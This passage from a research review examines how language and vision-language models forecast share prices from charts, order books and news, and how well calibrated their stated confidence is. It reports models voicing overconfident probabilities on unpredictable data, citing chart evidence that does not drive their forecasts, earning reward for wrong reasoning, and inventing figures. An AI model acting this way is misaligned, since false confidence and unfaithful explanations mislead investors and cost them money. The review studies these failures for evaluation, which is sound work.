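| Changed regimes | The same pattern appears in a trending, sideways or turbulent market | Be less confident, or abstain, in turbulence |

The no-signal set includes the charts that Wang scored both as a rise and as a fall. It also includes simulated outcomes that preserve the clustering of large moves but are equally likely to be rises or falls.

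For the edited pairs, Wang changed the underlying prices and volumes and redrew the chart, so the model never saw a blurred or blanked-out patch. For example, Wang turned a confirmed breakout into a failed one by lowering the last close below the edge of the recent range and shrinking the last volume bar. The older candles and the drawing style stayed the same.

The models returned a direction, the probability of a rise, and a confidence level, and they could abstain. They also had to name the patterns they detected, mark the regions of the chart they had relied on, and give a short explanation. Wang could then check whether the marked regions had affected the forecast.

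### How seven models responded

Wang tested four commercial models and three smaller models with public parameters (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-8B). The first two columns of figures come from the no-signal charts. "Distance from 50%" is the average gap between the stated probability and 50%. It measures overconfidence because the correct gap is zero. "Trend gap" is the difference in average probability between the fifth of charts with the strongest past returns and the fifth with the weakest.

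| Model | Distance from 50% (points) | Trend gap (points) | Trend weight | Pattern weight | Signal recovery (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 0.200 | −0.077 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 0.268 | −0.077 | 0.517 |
| Claude Sonnet | 16.1 | 16.6 | 0.372 | −0.171 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4o | 8.8 | 14.5 | 0.216 | −0.064 | 0.486 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.4 | 32.2 | 0.409 | 0.008 | 0.486 |
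| LLaVA-OV-7B | 3.6 | 11.3 | 0.208 | −0.020 | 0.469 |
| InternVL3-8B | 19.2 | 30.0 | 0.365 | 0.042 | 0.478 |

All seven models predicted a direction where there was none. Qwen2.5-VL-7B typically gave probabilities such as 72% or 28% for outcomes that could not be predicted from the chart. On the charts that Wang scored both ways, this overconfidence worsened its Brier score by at least 0.050, compared with at least 0.010 for GPT-5.3.

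The errors also followed the past trend in every model, as the forecasts from numerical returns in the previous section did. The smallest trend gap, 11.3 points, is well above the 4.4 points that Wang's test could reliably detect. But the models followed the trend less closely than a simple rule based on the last 20 periods' return, which had a gap of 71.7 points on the same charts.

The weights come from a regression on the no-signal charts and edited pairs together:

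ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b₁ × trend + b₂ × pattern + adjustments for prompt and drawing style + error

p is the stated probability of a rise, and the left side is zero when p is 50%. The trend is measured in standard deviations, and the pattern is 1 if the edit was bullish, −1 if it was bearish and 0 if there was none. If p starts at 50%, a trend one standard deviation stronger raises it to 55% for GPT-5.3 and 60% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while a bullish pattern lowers it to 46% for Claude Sonnet.

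The pattern weights of the three smaller models are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those of the four commercial models are negative, so on average these models responded to the pattern in the wrong direction. Wang traces this to charts in which the price rises on low volume, which the rule treats as a failed breakout and therefore a bearish sign. The models seem to have followed the direction of the last price move and ignored the volume.

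Wang emphasises that the trend weights are much larger than the pattern weights. The ratio depends partly on the units, because the trend weights are per standard deviation of trend and the pattern weights are for the presence of a pattern. The signs of the weights and the results for individual pairs are better evidence. The smaller models gave exactly the same probability for both charts in 86% to 96% of pairs. The commercial models did so in 15% to 67% of pairs, and when their two probabilities differed, the difference was in the right direction only 36% to 46% of the time.

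The models also did about as well as guessing at telling bullish signals from bearish ones. Their AUCs were between 0.469 and 0.517. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability of a rise to a randomly chosen chart with a bullish signal than to one with a bearish signal, so guessing would score about 0.5.

On the charts with reversed trend labels, a model that ignored the trend would have the same AUC whether outcomes followed the trend or went against it. For the seven models, AUC was 0.40 to 0.59 higher when outcomes followed the trend. The same model would therefore seem accurate to a user in a market where trends continue and worse than guessing in one where they reverse, even though it answered the same way in both. Wang reports no results for these models on the changed regimes.

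Swapping red and green candles shifted the average probability by at most half a percentage point, so the models were not simply treating one colour as a positive sign. But the wording of the prompt strongly affected two of the smaller models. The largest wording effect would move a probability from 50% to 74% for InternVL3-8B, but only to 52% for GPT-5.3.

### Do the stated reasons matter to the forecast?

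It is a problem when a model names a candlestick pattern as the reason for its forecast, then gives the same forecast after the pattern has gone. Ignoring the patterns isn't necessarily a mistake in itself. Wang doesn't claim that they predict real prices, and a sceptical analyst might ignore them too.

To measure how much a model's forecast depends on the evidence it cites, Wang edited the part of the chart the model had cited and, separately, made an equally large edit elsewhere. Suppose a model gives a 62% chance of a rise and cites the final candles. If editing those candles changes the forecast to 58%, and editing an unrelated stretch changes it to 61%, the score is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. A positive score means that the cited evidence affects the forecast more than other parts of the chart do.

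The seven models scored between −0.018 and 0.014. Claude Sonnet scored highest. Editing the evidence it cited had an effect on its forecast 1.4 percentage points larger than editing an arbitrary part of the chart did. Wang treats the smaller models' scores as zero, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's −0.018 is too large to dismiss as noise, because the test could detect differences of 0.004. Editing the evidence Qwen cited changed its forecast less than editing something else did. The test was less precise for the commercial models, so it can't rule out that their explanations are slightly faithful.

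Such an explanation is not a reliable account of how the model reached its answer. The scores may be low partly because these models respond so little to any small change. If the forecast depends mainly on the overall slope, no individual candle can matter much, and an explanation that cites one will mislead.

### Could the artificial charts be to blame?

If every model fails a test, the test may be impossible, so Wang trained vision-language models on the artificial rules to check. The strongest of these models reached an AUC of 0.963 and moved in the right direction in 91% of pairs, with ties counted as half. A conventional program that looked for the patterns in the data scored 0.964. The signals were therefore present and visible in the images.

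The strongest control also acquired a new bias toward predicting against trends in general. On the reversed trend labels, its AUC was 0.465 higher when outcomes went against the trend than when they followed it. It also remained overconfident in the no-signal market, where its forecasts were 15.7 points from 50%. A recalibrated version largely fixed both problems. It reduced the AUC difference to 0.019 and the distance from 50% to 5.8 points, and its forecasts still moved correctly in 83% of pairs.

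Artificial charts may also contain traces of how they were made. A program could distinguish the edited charts from the no-signal ones with an AUC of 0.93, so the models might have responded to those traces rather than the patterns. To address this, Wang recalculated the results with more weight on the edited charts whose backgrounds looked most natural.

The share of pairs in which models moved correctly hardly changed, ranging from 43% to 51% before the adjustment and from 41% to 51% after it. But AUC fell from about 0.5 to between 0.31 and 0.34, which means that the models mostly ranked the signals the wrong way round on the natural-looking charts. The adjustment therefore doesn't support the idea that artificial backgrounds were hiding a real skill. Wang acknowledges that it can't rule out traces that nobody recorded.

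Newer models may read the patterns better than the ones tested. GPT-5.3 is no longer one of the strongest, and Wang identifies the Anthropic model only as "Claude Sonnet API". The method should still work on newer models, because the artificial outcomes can't appear in any training data that predates the test.

### Finding predictability in a random market

Wang's models had already been trained on internet text, so their errors could come from almost anything in that text. Chen and Glasserman (2026) removed that possibility in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* by training models from scratch on a simulated market.

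An order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. New orders add offers, while cancellations and trades remove them. The simulation had only three prices, with at most five units on offer at each, which gives 756 possible books. At every step, each event the rules allowed was equally likely, so what happened next depended only on the current book, not on how the market had reached it.

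Chen and Glasserman trained transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, to predict the next event in millions of simulated sequences. One model learned from short random sequences, another from longer random sequences, and a third from the shortest routes between two books. When asked to get from one book to another, the models broke no rules in 95% to 99% of attempts and found efficient routes. The model trained on the shorter random sequences took the shortest route 91% of the time, although only 10% of its training examples did.

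Chen and Glasserman tested whether a model that follows the rules this well also understands the market. They used pairs of histories that ended in the same order book, so anything that can follow one history can also follow the other. They had the model generate 30 continuations of one history, then checked whether it gave every step a probability above 1% after the other history. The score in the table is the share of 1,000 cases in which all 30 continuations passed this check.

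They also measured how much the model's probabilities depended on the history. For each book, they took ten histories and compared the forecast after each one with the average of all ten forecasts. The "history effect" is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 when the history makes no difference, as it should be here, and an effect of 0.16 means 16 percentage points of probability moved from some outcomes to others.

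| Forecaster | Valid sequences | Same continuations accepted | History effect, next event | History effect, next three events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, shortest routes | 99.4% | 61.1% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Transformer, shorter random sequences | 98.5% | 42.0% | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Transformer, longer random sequences | 95.5% | 48.0% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Frequency table | 0.7% | 99.9% | 0.01 or less | 0.01 |

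The frequency table counts how often each event followed each book in the training data. It can't plan a route, so it almost never produces a valid sequence that reaches the target, but it correctly ignores the history. The training data therefore contained enough information to forecast well, and the transformers' errors came from what they learned from it.

In one example, two different histories led to the same order book. The transformer gave a 27.8% chance that the next event would be a particular buy order after one history, and 0.2% after the other. A trader using the model would think the order flow had revealed something, even though the two situations were identical. Chen and Glasserman chose a striking case, and the average effect on the next event was much smaller. That average effect roughly tripled over three events because the errors accumulated.

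Chen and Glasserman used regressions to test whether six features of the order history affected the model's errors. They ran 12 regressions for the model trained on shorter sequences, covering four types of order and three horizons. In eight of them, at least one feature had a statistically significant effect. If none of the features mattered and the tests were independent, about three of the 12 would be expected to show such an effect by chance. After a history with many buy orders, the model predicted fewer buy orders next. This reversal pattern was not in the data, and it differed from the results of the earlier tests, in which chatbots tended to predict that trends would continue.

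The comparison with the frequency table is a little unfair to the transformer, which has to work out the current book from a list of events, while the table receives it directly. A chatbot that receives a price history faces the same problem as the transformer. The difficulty grew with the size of the market. In a simulation with 41,553 possible books and three times as much training data, the models trained on random sequences accepted the same continuations in only 23% to 24% of cases. In the small market, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the original, gave very similar results.

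These models were trained only on one artificial market, so the figures don't apply to ChatGPT or Claude. But the study shows that fluent output that follows the rules is poor evidence that a model has learned what determines the next price.

### What causes the inventions?

Training a model to predict the next token is the only commonly proposed cause that these experiments address directly. Chen and Glasserman show that a transformer trained this way can find patterns in data that have none. But the training goal doesn't itself reward finding false patterns. The model's loss on each event is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave that event, and its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true ones. The frequency table also estimated the probability of the next event from the same data, without finding false patterns. The problem seems to be how the transformer keeps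 track of the market's state. Chen and Glasserman suggest that larger datasets or new training methods are needed, but they did not compare training goals.

Splitting numbers into tokens could plausibly cause models to misread prices, but the evidence is indirect. The digit-spacing experiments that Zhang and Zhang describe measured how accurately models forecast, not whether they invented patterns. Models can also invent patterns without token splitting, since they found nonexistent patterns in the simulated order book, where each event was a single token.

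Commentators routinely explain price moves after the fact, and a model trained on their articles could learn to give a confident reason for any chart. Gao and colleagues suggest that such text teaches models to extrapolate. Commentary can't be the whole explanation, because the order-book models invented patterns without being trained on any. It might still explain why chatbots tend to predict that trends will continue, and why they describe trends in the language of technical analysis. No one has tested the role of commentary by varying a model's training data. One way to do so would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with financial journalism and one without.

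Scoring may also encourage models to guess. Suppose a developer gives one point for the correct direction and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a chart with no signal, a guess scores half a point on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so training on this score favours guessing. If the developer deducted more than one point for a wrong answer, "I don't know" would be the better response on such a chart.

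FinZero's training shows how this could also affect explanations. Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for predicting the right direction, using the required format and writing more reasoning, up to 200 tokens. The reward also depended on the model's stated confidence, which encourages some expression of doubt. But no reward depended on whether the reasoning matched the chart, so an answer that misread the Bollinger Bands but happened to get the direction right could earn the full reward. Testing whether these rewards caused the false reasoning would require training a second model with a reward for accurate readings, which the researchers did not do.

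## Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

FinZero's muddled reading of the Bollinger Bands came with a confidence score of 75. Readers can trust such a score only if it is well calibrated.

A model can state its confidence as a number, such as "75% likely to rise", or as a range, such as "between −11% and +10% next month". A language model also computes a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. Its reply doesn't show these probabilities, but software can often read the ones it gave to "up" and "down", which are another measure of its confidence. They can differ from the confidence it states. For example, a model might give the token "up" a probability of 98% and then write that it is 70% confident.

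### Numbers that a model states

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models on a diverse set of tasks and found that the models, like people, were more confident than accurate on average. The seven models in Wang's no-signal market were also overconfident.

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank ten stocks and to give its confidence in the ranking as a probability from 0 to 1. Its stated confidence averaged 0.73, although the rankings were uninformative. Adjusting for confidence did not make the forecasts more accurate.

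It is also unclear what the 0.73 refers to. Ten stocks can finish in about 3.6 million orders, so nobody could be 73% sure of the exact order. A user who asks a chatbot how confident it is "in this analysis" gets a similarly vague number. Asking for the chance that the price will be higher in 30 days than today at least gives the user a number they can check.

In *Out of the Black Box*, Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026) asked GPT-4o whether news articles were good or bad for a company's share price, and how confident it was in each answer. It stated a confidence of exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases, and nearly all the other confidence values also had a single decimal digit.

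They then ran the model 100 times on each of 500 articles on which it was almost undecided, so that it sometimes answered "good" and sometimes "bad" about the same article. Its stated confidence was on average 0.034 higher when it had answered "good", about a third of a standard deviation. The evidence in the article can't explain this difference, because it was the same each time. Once the model has written an answer, that answer becomes part of the text it continues, and so affects the confidence it states next. "Good" was always option A, so the higher confidence may have come from the letter rather than the good news.

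### An 80% range that held 69% of outcomes

A predicted range is easier to check than a vague confidence score. Chen and colleagues picked 50 months at random between 1926 and 2023, and ten stocks of different sizes for each month. They gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns for each stock, without its name, and asked for the next month's expected return and an 80% prediction interval. The model gave usable answers for 485 of the 500 cases.

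The table compares these forecasts with a simple alternative that uses the average of the past returns as the expected return and their 10th and 90th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

| | Read off the past returns | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average low value | −10.7% | −10.8% |
| Average expected return | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Average high value | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Outcomes below the interval | 11.4% | 11.4% |
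| Outcomes inside the interval | 78.0% | 69.3% |
| Outcomes above the interval | 10.6% | 19.3% |

If the true coverage were 80% and the outcomes were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/485), or 1.8 percentage points. GPT-4o's 69.3% would then be about six standard errors below 80%. But the ten stocks in each month tend to move together, so the outcomes are not independent. In the extreme case where all ten always hit or missed together, the test would contain only about 50 independent outcomes, and the gap would be 1.9 standard errors. The actual gap is between these two figures.

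The comparison with past returns is more convincing because it uses nearly the same stocks and months. Unusually turbulent months would have pushed more outcomes outside both intervals, but the simple interval based on past returns still contained 78% of them.

GPT-4o's low values were about right, but returns exceeded its high values nearly twice as often as they should have. A share can lose at most 100% but can gain far more, so large gains stretch the upper end of the distribution. On average, GPT-4o's high value was only 8.3 points above its expected return, while its low value was 12.8 points below. In the past returns, the two distances were nearly equal. Setting the high value too low would be most dangerous for someone betting on a fall, who loses more the further the price rises.

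GPT-4o widened its intervals when the researchers asked for 90% or 98% instead of 80%, but the wider intervals fell further short of the historical ones. Changing the prompt hardly helped. The best of the four prompts they tried, which told the model to think step by step, raised the coverage of its 80% interval to 71.9%.

People have done much worse than GPT-4o in some surveys. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which company finance chiefs gave 80% intervals for the stock market's return, and only 36% of outcomes fell inside. The finance chiefs were forecasting the whole market rather than single stocks, so their figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's. In another study, people who received historical data did better than the finance chiefs, but their intervals barely widened when the researchers asked for a higher level of certainty. GPT-4o therefore seems better than many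 people at describing risk, but it still does worse than two percentiles that a spreadsheet can calculate.

### Optimistic forecasts, and how the chart changes them

GPT-4o's expected returns averaged 2.0% a month, while the past returns in its prompts averaged 1.38% and the actual returns averaged 1.12%. Compounded over a year, these would be 27%, 18% and 14%. The forecasts were significantly higher than the past returns, but monthly returns vary so much that the difference between the forecasts and the actual returns was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). An earlier run with 10,000 prompts did find a highly significant difference between forecasts and actual returns.

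The model rarely forecast a loss, but this can't explain much of its optimism. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the optimism to it because fewer than 1% of the model's expected returns were negative. However, at least 95% of the historical averages were 0.25% or higher, so few forecasts should have been negative anyway. The model's median forecast was also too high, at 2.1% compared with a historical median of 1.3%.

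Longer forecasts were even more optimistic. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.11%. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $126,000 in ten years.

The type of chart also affected the forecasts. The researchers drew the latest 12 months of each stock's history either as a line of prices or as bars showing each month's return. Return charts produced forecasts above the historical average, and price charts produced forecasts below it. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, more than the average stock gained in a month. Asking the model for a future price rather than a future return made little difference.

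Return charts made GPT-4o more optimistic than price charts did, but they made people less optimistic in the human experiment that this test copied. A user can therefore get a more or less optimistic forecast from the same data by uploading a different chart, without a warning in either case.

### Does the model's internal probability do better?

Chen, Didisheim and Somoza argue that the useful information is in the token probabilities. They had GPT-4o answer "A" for good news or "B" for bad, and calculated

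p = P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)), inner confidence = |p − ½|

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities the model gave to the two letters. If it gave 72% to A, 18% to B and the rest to other tokens, p would be 80% and inner confidence would be 0.3. The highest possible value is 0.5.

They first applied this to 100,000 company news articles published after the model's training cutoff. The model's answer matched the direction of the share price that day about 51% of the time in the fifth of cases with the lowest inner confidence, and 64.7% of the time in the highest fifth. This was not strictly a forecast, because the articles came out between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and the researchers measured the price move from the market's opening, so some of the move had already happened.

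Their second test did forecast. It traded shares at the next morning's opening price based on overnight news, buying after good news and betting on a fall after bad news. The table shows annual returns above that of a safe investment.

| News used | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39.6% | 4.24 |
| High inner confidence | 49.6% | 5.15 |
| Low inner confidence | −9.8% | −0.39 |
| High stated confidence | 40.8% | 3.71 |

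Filtering by inner confidence removed about 18% of the articles and improved the Sharpe ratio by a statistically significant amount, while filtering by stated confidence did not improve it. These returns leave out trading costs, which would be high for a strategy that trades hundreds of stocks every day and earns most in small companies whose shares are hard to trade.

The model's inner confidence was useful only for ranking forecasts. In a related test with slightly different prompts, it averaged about 0.48, meaning the model gave its chosen letter a probability of about 98%. Even the most confident fifth of its answers in the first test were right only 65% of the time. Read literally, the internal probability is more misleading than a stated confidence of 80%.

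*Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) also forecast share prices from news, but found less benefit from using confidence. It compared several measures of confidence, including stated numbers and token probabilities, in two small models. None did much to identify the correct forecasts. This could be because the models were far smaller than leading chatbots, or because the stocks came from the Nasdaq-100, where the market absorbs news faster than it does for small companies.

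Neither study tested forecasts from prices alone. The method would work on those forecasts only if some were clearly more accurate than others. Forecasts from news articles vary in accuracy because a lawsuit usually has a more obvious meaning for a company than a conference speech does. Forecasts from price charts may vary much less.

Singh and Rezaeimanesh give a formula that limits how much a user can raise the hit rate by keeping only the most confident forecasts. If the user keeps a fraction φ of forecasts, the hit rate can rise by at most √(V(1 − φ)/φ), where V is the variance of the true hit rate across confidence levels. For the top fifth, this limit is twice the standard deviation of the true hit rate. If that standard deviation were one percentage point, the hit rate could rise by at most two points. The one-point figure is assumed, but it is plausible given that specialised networks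 get only 52% to 53% of forecasts right. Confirming a two-point improvement would take thousands of forecasts.

A model's confidence may also reflect only the past trend, as it did in Wang's no-signal market. If so, choosing the most confident forecasts could just mean choosing the charts with the steepest trends.

A test on old prices could also make inner confidence look like a better guide to accuracy than it is. When Chen, Didisheim and Somoza asked GPT-4o for past daily returns of stock indices, its inner confidence was highest when it recalled the returns correctly. A filter based on inner confidence would favour prices that the model had memorised.

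Most users couldn't apply the method anyway, because chatbots normally display only text. Developers can get token probabilities from many models, but if the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

If a model is wrong in a consistent way, a user can correct its probabilities without changing the model. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a stated probability p into a corrected probability q:

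ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

The values of a and b come from past forecasts and their outcomes. The correction pulls forecasts towards 50% if a is below 1 and pushes them towards 0% or 100% if a is above 1. Changing b moves all forecasts up or down. If the forecasts contain no information, the best value of a is zero, and every corrected forecast equals the base rate, which is the share of past cases in which the price rose.

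The right correction varies with the question. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a system for forecasting world events became more accurate when Platt scaling pushed its probabilities towards the extremes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried Platt scaling with fixed parameters (a = √3, b = 0), which turns 70% into 81%, but the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that one model tended to be overconfident on questions from the betting site Polymarket but underconfident on questions about economic data, so it needed a separate adjustment for each source.

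*Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (Zając and Dyrek, 2026) reports the most relevant test for share prices. They tested Jev, a model that reads text or data and returns a probability instead of a written answer. Every Friday from January 2025, they asked it whether the Nasdaq-100 would be lower four weeks later. Three of the four kinds of input drew on news, and the fourth contained only past returns, volatility and the index's distance from its one-year high.

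The probability Jev gave for a fall averaged 48%, but the index fell only 38% of the time. The researchers corrected this by shifting all the forecasts so their average matched the index's long-run rate of falls, about 37%. A forecast of 55%, for example, became about 43%. This reduced the average gap between forecast and observed frequencies from 10 percentage points to 1.5.

The 88 weekly forecasts cover overlapping four-week periods, so they amount to only about 22 separate forecasts, and the observed 38% has a standard error of about 10 points. The long-run rate, which covers more than 2,000 weeks, is stronger evidence that Jev was too pessimistic. Jev also gave average probabilities of 16% to 24% for a drop of more than 10%, but such drops followed only about 4% of weeks.

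Zając and Dyrek then used the probabilities to decide how much to invest each week. Investing based on the original forecasts earned 3.1% a year, compared with 14.5% for the shifted forecasts and 15.3% for holding an index fund. The shifted forecasts did better mostly because they no longer kept the investor out of a rising market. None of the forecasts they tested predicted direction better than the historical base rate.

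Platt scaling made Jev's forecasts worse, probably because it was fitted to few recent outcomes, starting with just 26. The shift was based on decades of index history. A correction that suits one model may not suit another, since Jev was too pessimistic and GPT-4o was too optimistic.

In *Comparing Vision-Instruct LLMs, Vision-Based Deep Learning, and Numeric Models*, Chen (2025) fine-tuned two small models on candlestick charts of Apple, Tencent and Toyota, and reported a large benefit from Platt scaling. For Apple, scaling raised one model's hit rate from 79% to 86%. These rates are far too high to accept from three stocks. Neighbouring 20-day charts can share 19 days, so if the test charts were chosen at random, most of their data was also in the training charts.

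The study also measured how often the forecasts were right, rather than whether their probabilities were accurate. Rescaling can change a hit rate only if it switches some forecasts between "up" and "down". Singh and Rezaeimanesh point out that rescaling can't change which forecasts the model is most confident about.

### Newer models on prediction markets

Most of the recent calibration tests use questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the text of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. On questions settled from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Using the overall share of "yes" outcomes as the probability for every question would have scored about 0.216.

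The Claude models therefore had some skill, but newer versions did no better. Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. According to the dates Li, Li and Cong list, three of the four models had training cutoffs after the test period began, so look-ahead bias may have inflated their scores.

An earlier test, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), had less favourable results. It used questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, that were settled after the models' training. According to Li, Li and Cong's summary, the models were systematically overconfident, and most scored worse than the base rate.

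Neither result is much evidence of how well models forecast from price charts. General knowledge can help with a question about an election or the weather, because some outcomes are much more likely than others. A share's direction over a few days is close to a coin toss, and a forecaster who always gave the base rate would score about 0.25. A score of 0.19 is modest on Polymarket but would be extraordinary for daily share prices. Only 14 of the questions in the later period were about finance, too few to judge the models on that subject.

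### What a false 75% can cost

Suppose a chatbot says that a trade has a 75% chance of success, but trades like it succeed 51% of the time. An investor with $10,000 uses the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, the stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of the account, where p is the chance of winning. The investor would stake $5,000 using the chatbot's 75%, but $200 using the actual 51%.

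If the investor makes ten such bets and wins five, staking half the account each time leaves $10,000 × 1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about $2,370, while staking 2% each time leaves about $9,980. With half the account staked each time, even six wins would leave only $7,120. The investor would need at least seven wins to make a profit, and the chance of that is 19%.

Few share trades are this extreme unless the investor borrows. To lose half an account on a 5% fall, an investor needs a position ten times the size of the account. Without borrowing, they would lose 5%. But heavy borrowing is easy in cryptocurrency markets, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's bitcoin trade in Alpha Arena showed.

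Overconfidence can cause the same problem in automated systems. Singh and Rezaeimanesh set the size of each trade with the same formula, then scaled the trades to reach a target level of risk. When the scale didn't match the model's confidence scores, the actual risk was far from the target. In the clearest case, a system using uncorrected confidence took up to 2.8 times its intended risk.

An investor needs far fewer forecasts to detect this kind of overconfidence than to confirm a small amount of skill. Distinguishing a 51% hit rate from 50% takes about 10,000 independent forecasts. But if a chatbot's "75%" forecasts are right only 51% of the time, its hit rate over 50 independent forecasts would typically be almost four standard errors below 75%.

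## Do training, more information or human guidance improve the forecasts?

Chatbot users can try to get better forecasts by writing a more detailed prompt, supplying news or company accounts, correcting the chatbot's mistakes, or switching to a model trained on market data. Warnings against extrapolating too much from past prices only partly corrected the forecasts, but two economists at Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, report much larger improvements from more elaborate help.

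### Ten months of Spanish share picks

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in the IBEX 35, Spain's main share index, every month from April 2025 to January 2026. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning a better expected return over the coming month. The chatbots could search the web, so the test did not limit them to past prices.

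The simple prompt told the chatbot to act as a financial manager and let it choose the method. The structured prompt supplied a scoring formula in which valuation and growth counted for 20% each, and financial health, technical indicators, industry outlook and sentiment for 15% each. The technical indicators were momentum and the relative strength index (RSI), which compares a share's recent gains and losses.

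In the third version, a person checked the answers to the structured prompt and had the chatbot fix wrong sums, outdated figures and misread ratios. The study calls this "chain-of-thought reasoning", a term that usually means a model writing out its steps without human help.

Each month, the researchers bought the five shares with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. The table shows the average monthly return above that of the index. The hit rate is the proportion of forecasts, across all 35 companies, that correctly placed the company above or below the index.

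| Chatbot | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Corrected by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −0.7% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.7% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.9% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average return | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Average hit rate | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that language models have no meaningful predictive power when given simple prompts, but can beat the market with enough guidance and supervision.

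### Can guided chatbots beat the market?

With human correction, the average excess return was 2.8 standard errors above zero for Gemini, 2.1 for Perplexity, 1.9 for ChatGPT and 1.8 for DeepSeek. Only Gemini's was significant at the usual 5% level, which requires about 2.3 standard errors when there are only ten monthly observations.

The study reports stronger evidence, including a figure of 3.0 for Perplexity, because it adjusts for correlation between neighbouring months. That adjustment is unreliable with so little data.

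ChatGPT's monthly hit rate with structured prompts also varied widely, from 34.3% (12 of 35 companies) to 71.4% (25 of 35). If each month's 35 forecasts were independent, the monthly rate would have a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, and luck alone would typically put the best and worst of ten months about 26 points apart. The actual gap was 37 points, which suggests that many forecasts in the same month succeeded or failed together. With that much variation, the ten-month average of 56.9% has a standard error of about four points, so it is less than two standard errors above 50%.

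Even 50% may be the wrong baseline. If only 45% of the companies beat the index, always answering "below" would score 55%, about the same as the simple prompts did. The study doesn't report the real share, but it does report an F1 score, which gives equal weight to identifying the winners and the losers. Always answering "below" would score about 0.35, while the chatbots averaged 0.525 to 0.552, so they were not just repeating one answer. Their margin over a no-skill baseline is still unknown.

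The return calculation is also odd. In a portfolio that buys five shares and bets against five others, general market moves largely cancel out. Subtracting the index's return adds a bet against the market, which makes the forecasts look better when the index falls and worse when it rises.

The gains from structured prompts may have come from the formula rather than the chatbots. The formula favours cheap, growing companies with rising share prices, and a spreadsheet could apply it without arithmetic errors. The study didn't compare the chatbots with such a spreadsheet, so it doesn't show what they added.

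Human correction raised the average return but slightly lowered the hit rate. The person's dialogues with the model could also continue after the first trading day of the month. The person was supposed to use only earlier information, but anyone who has seen the first days' prices may unconsciously challenge scores more strongly when they look wrong. Hiding the new prices from that person would have prevented this.

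### Adding official filings

The researchers also uploaded each company's regulatory filings from the previous month, asked for a score based on them, and averaged it with the original score. They did this with ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek but not Gemini, because its free version could not process attachments when the test began.

With structured prompts, the average return across chatbots fell from 2.2% to 1.7% a month, and with human correction it fell from 3.0% to 2.0%. Part of the fall comes from leaving out Gemini, one of the best performers. The researchers attribute most of the fall to DeepSeek, which often failed to read long filings to the end.

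For ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, the filings raised the average return from 1.7% to 2.5% and the hit rate from 57.4% to 58.5%. The hit rate rose from 56.0% to 59.0% with simple prompts but hardly changed with structured prompts or human correction. Filings may therefore help most when the user gives the chatbot little else to work with, although a three-point difference over ten months could easily be luck.

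The study's best result, a cumulative 40.2% above the index, came from Perplexity with both filings and human correction. With 21 combinations of chatbot, prompt and filings tested, some of that gain is probably luck.

### Twenty-two kinds of error

The study's list of errors is more useful than the returns it reports, because a user can check a chatbot's answer for the same errors. The table gives the researchers' example of each.

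| Stage | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Wrong company | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group |
| | Invented figure | Used a closing price of 18.40 that was not in the data |
| | Mismatched periods | Combined 2025 earnings with a 2024 share price |
| | Misread table | Took a price-to-earnings ratio of 18.34 from the wrong row |
| | Erratic searching | Consulted dozens of sources for one query and two for a similar one |
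| Interpreting data | Misunderstood ratio | Treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as bad, when it may mean the share is cheap |
| | False precision | Turned the word "overvalued" into a price-to-earnings ratio of 22 |
| | Misapplied formula | Judged earnings growth from a single figure |
| | Mixed currencies | Combined debt in dollars with a market value in euros |
| | Inconsistent scaling | Converted figures to scores differently in similar queries |
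| | Unsuitable measure | Used one country's data for the risk of a multinational company |
| Calculating | Wrong total | Gave a weighted score of 0.71 instead of 0.56 |
| | Carried-over result | Repeated an old score after showing new calculations |
| | Skipped step | Did not calculate the RSI despite having the data |
| | Distorted missing value | Replaced missing earnings with zero |
| | Unstable output | Gave 0.75, then a different score for an equivalent prompt |
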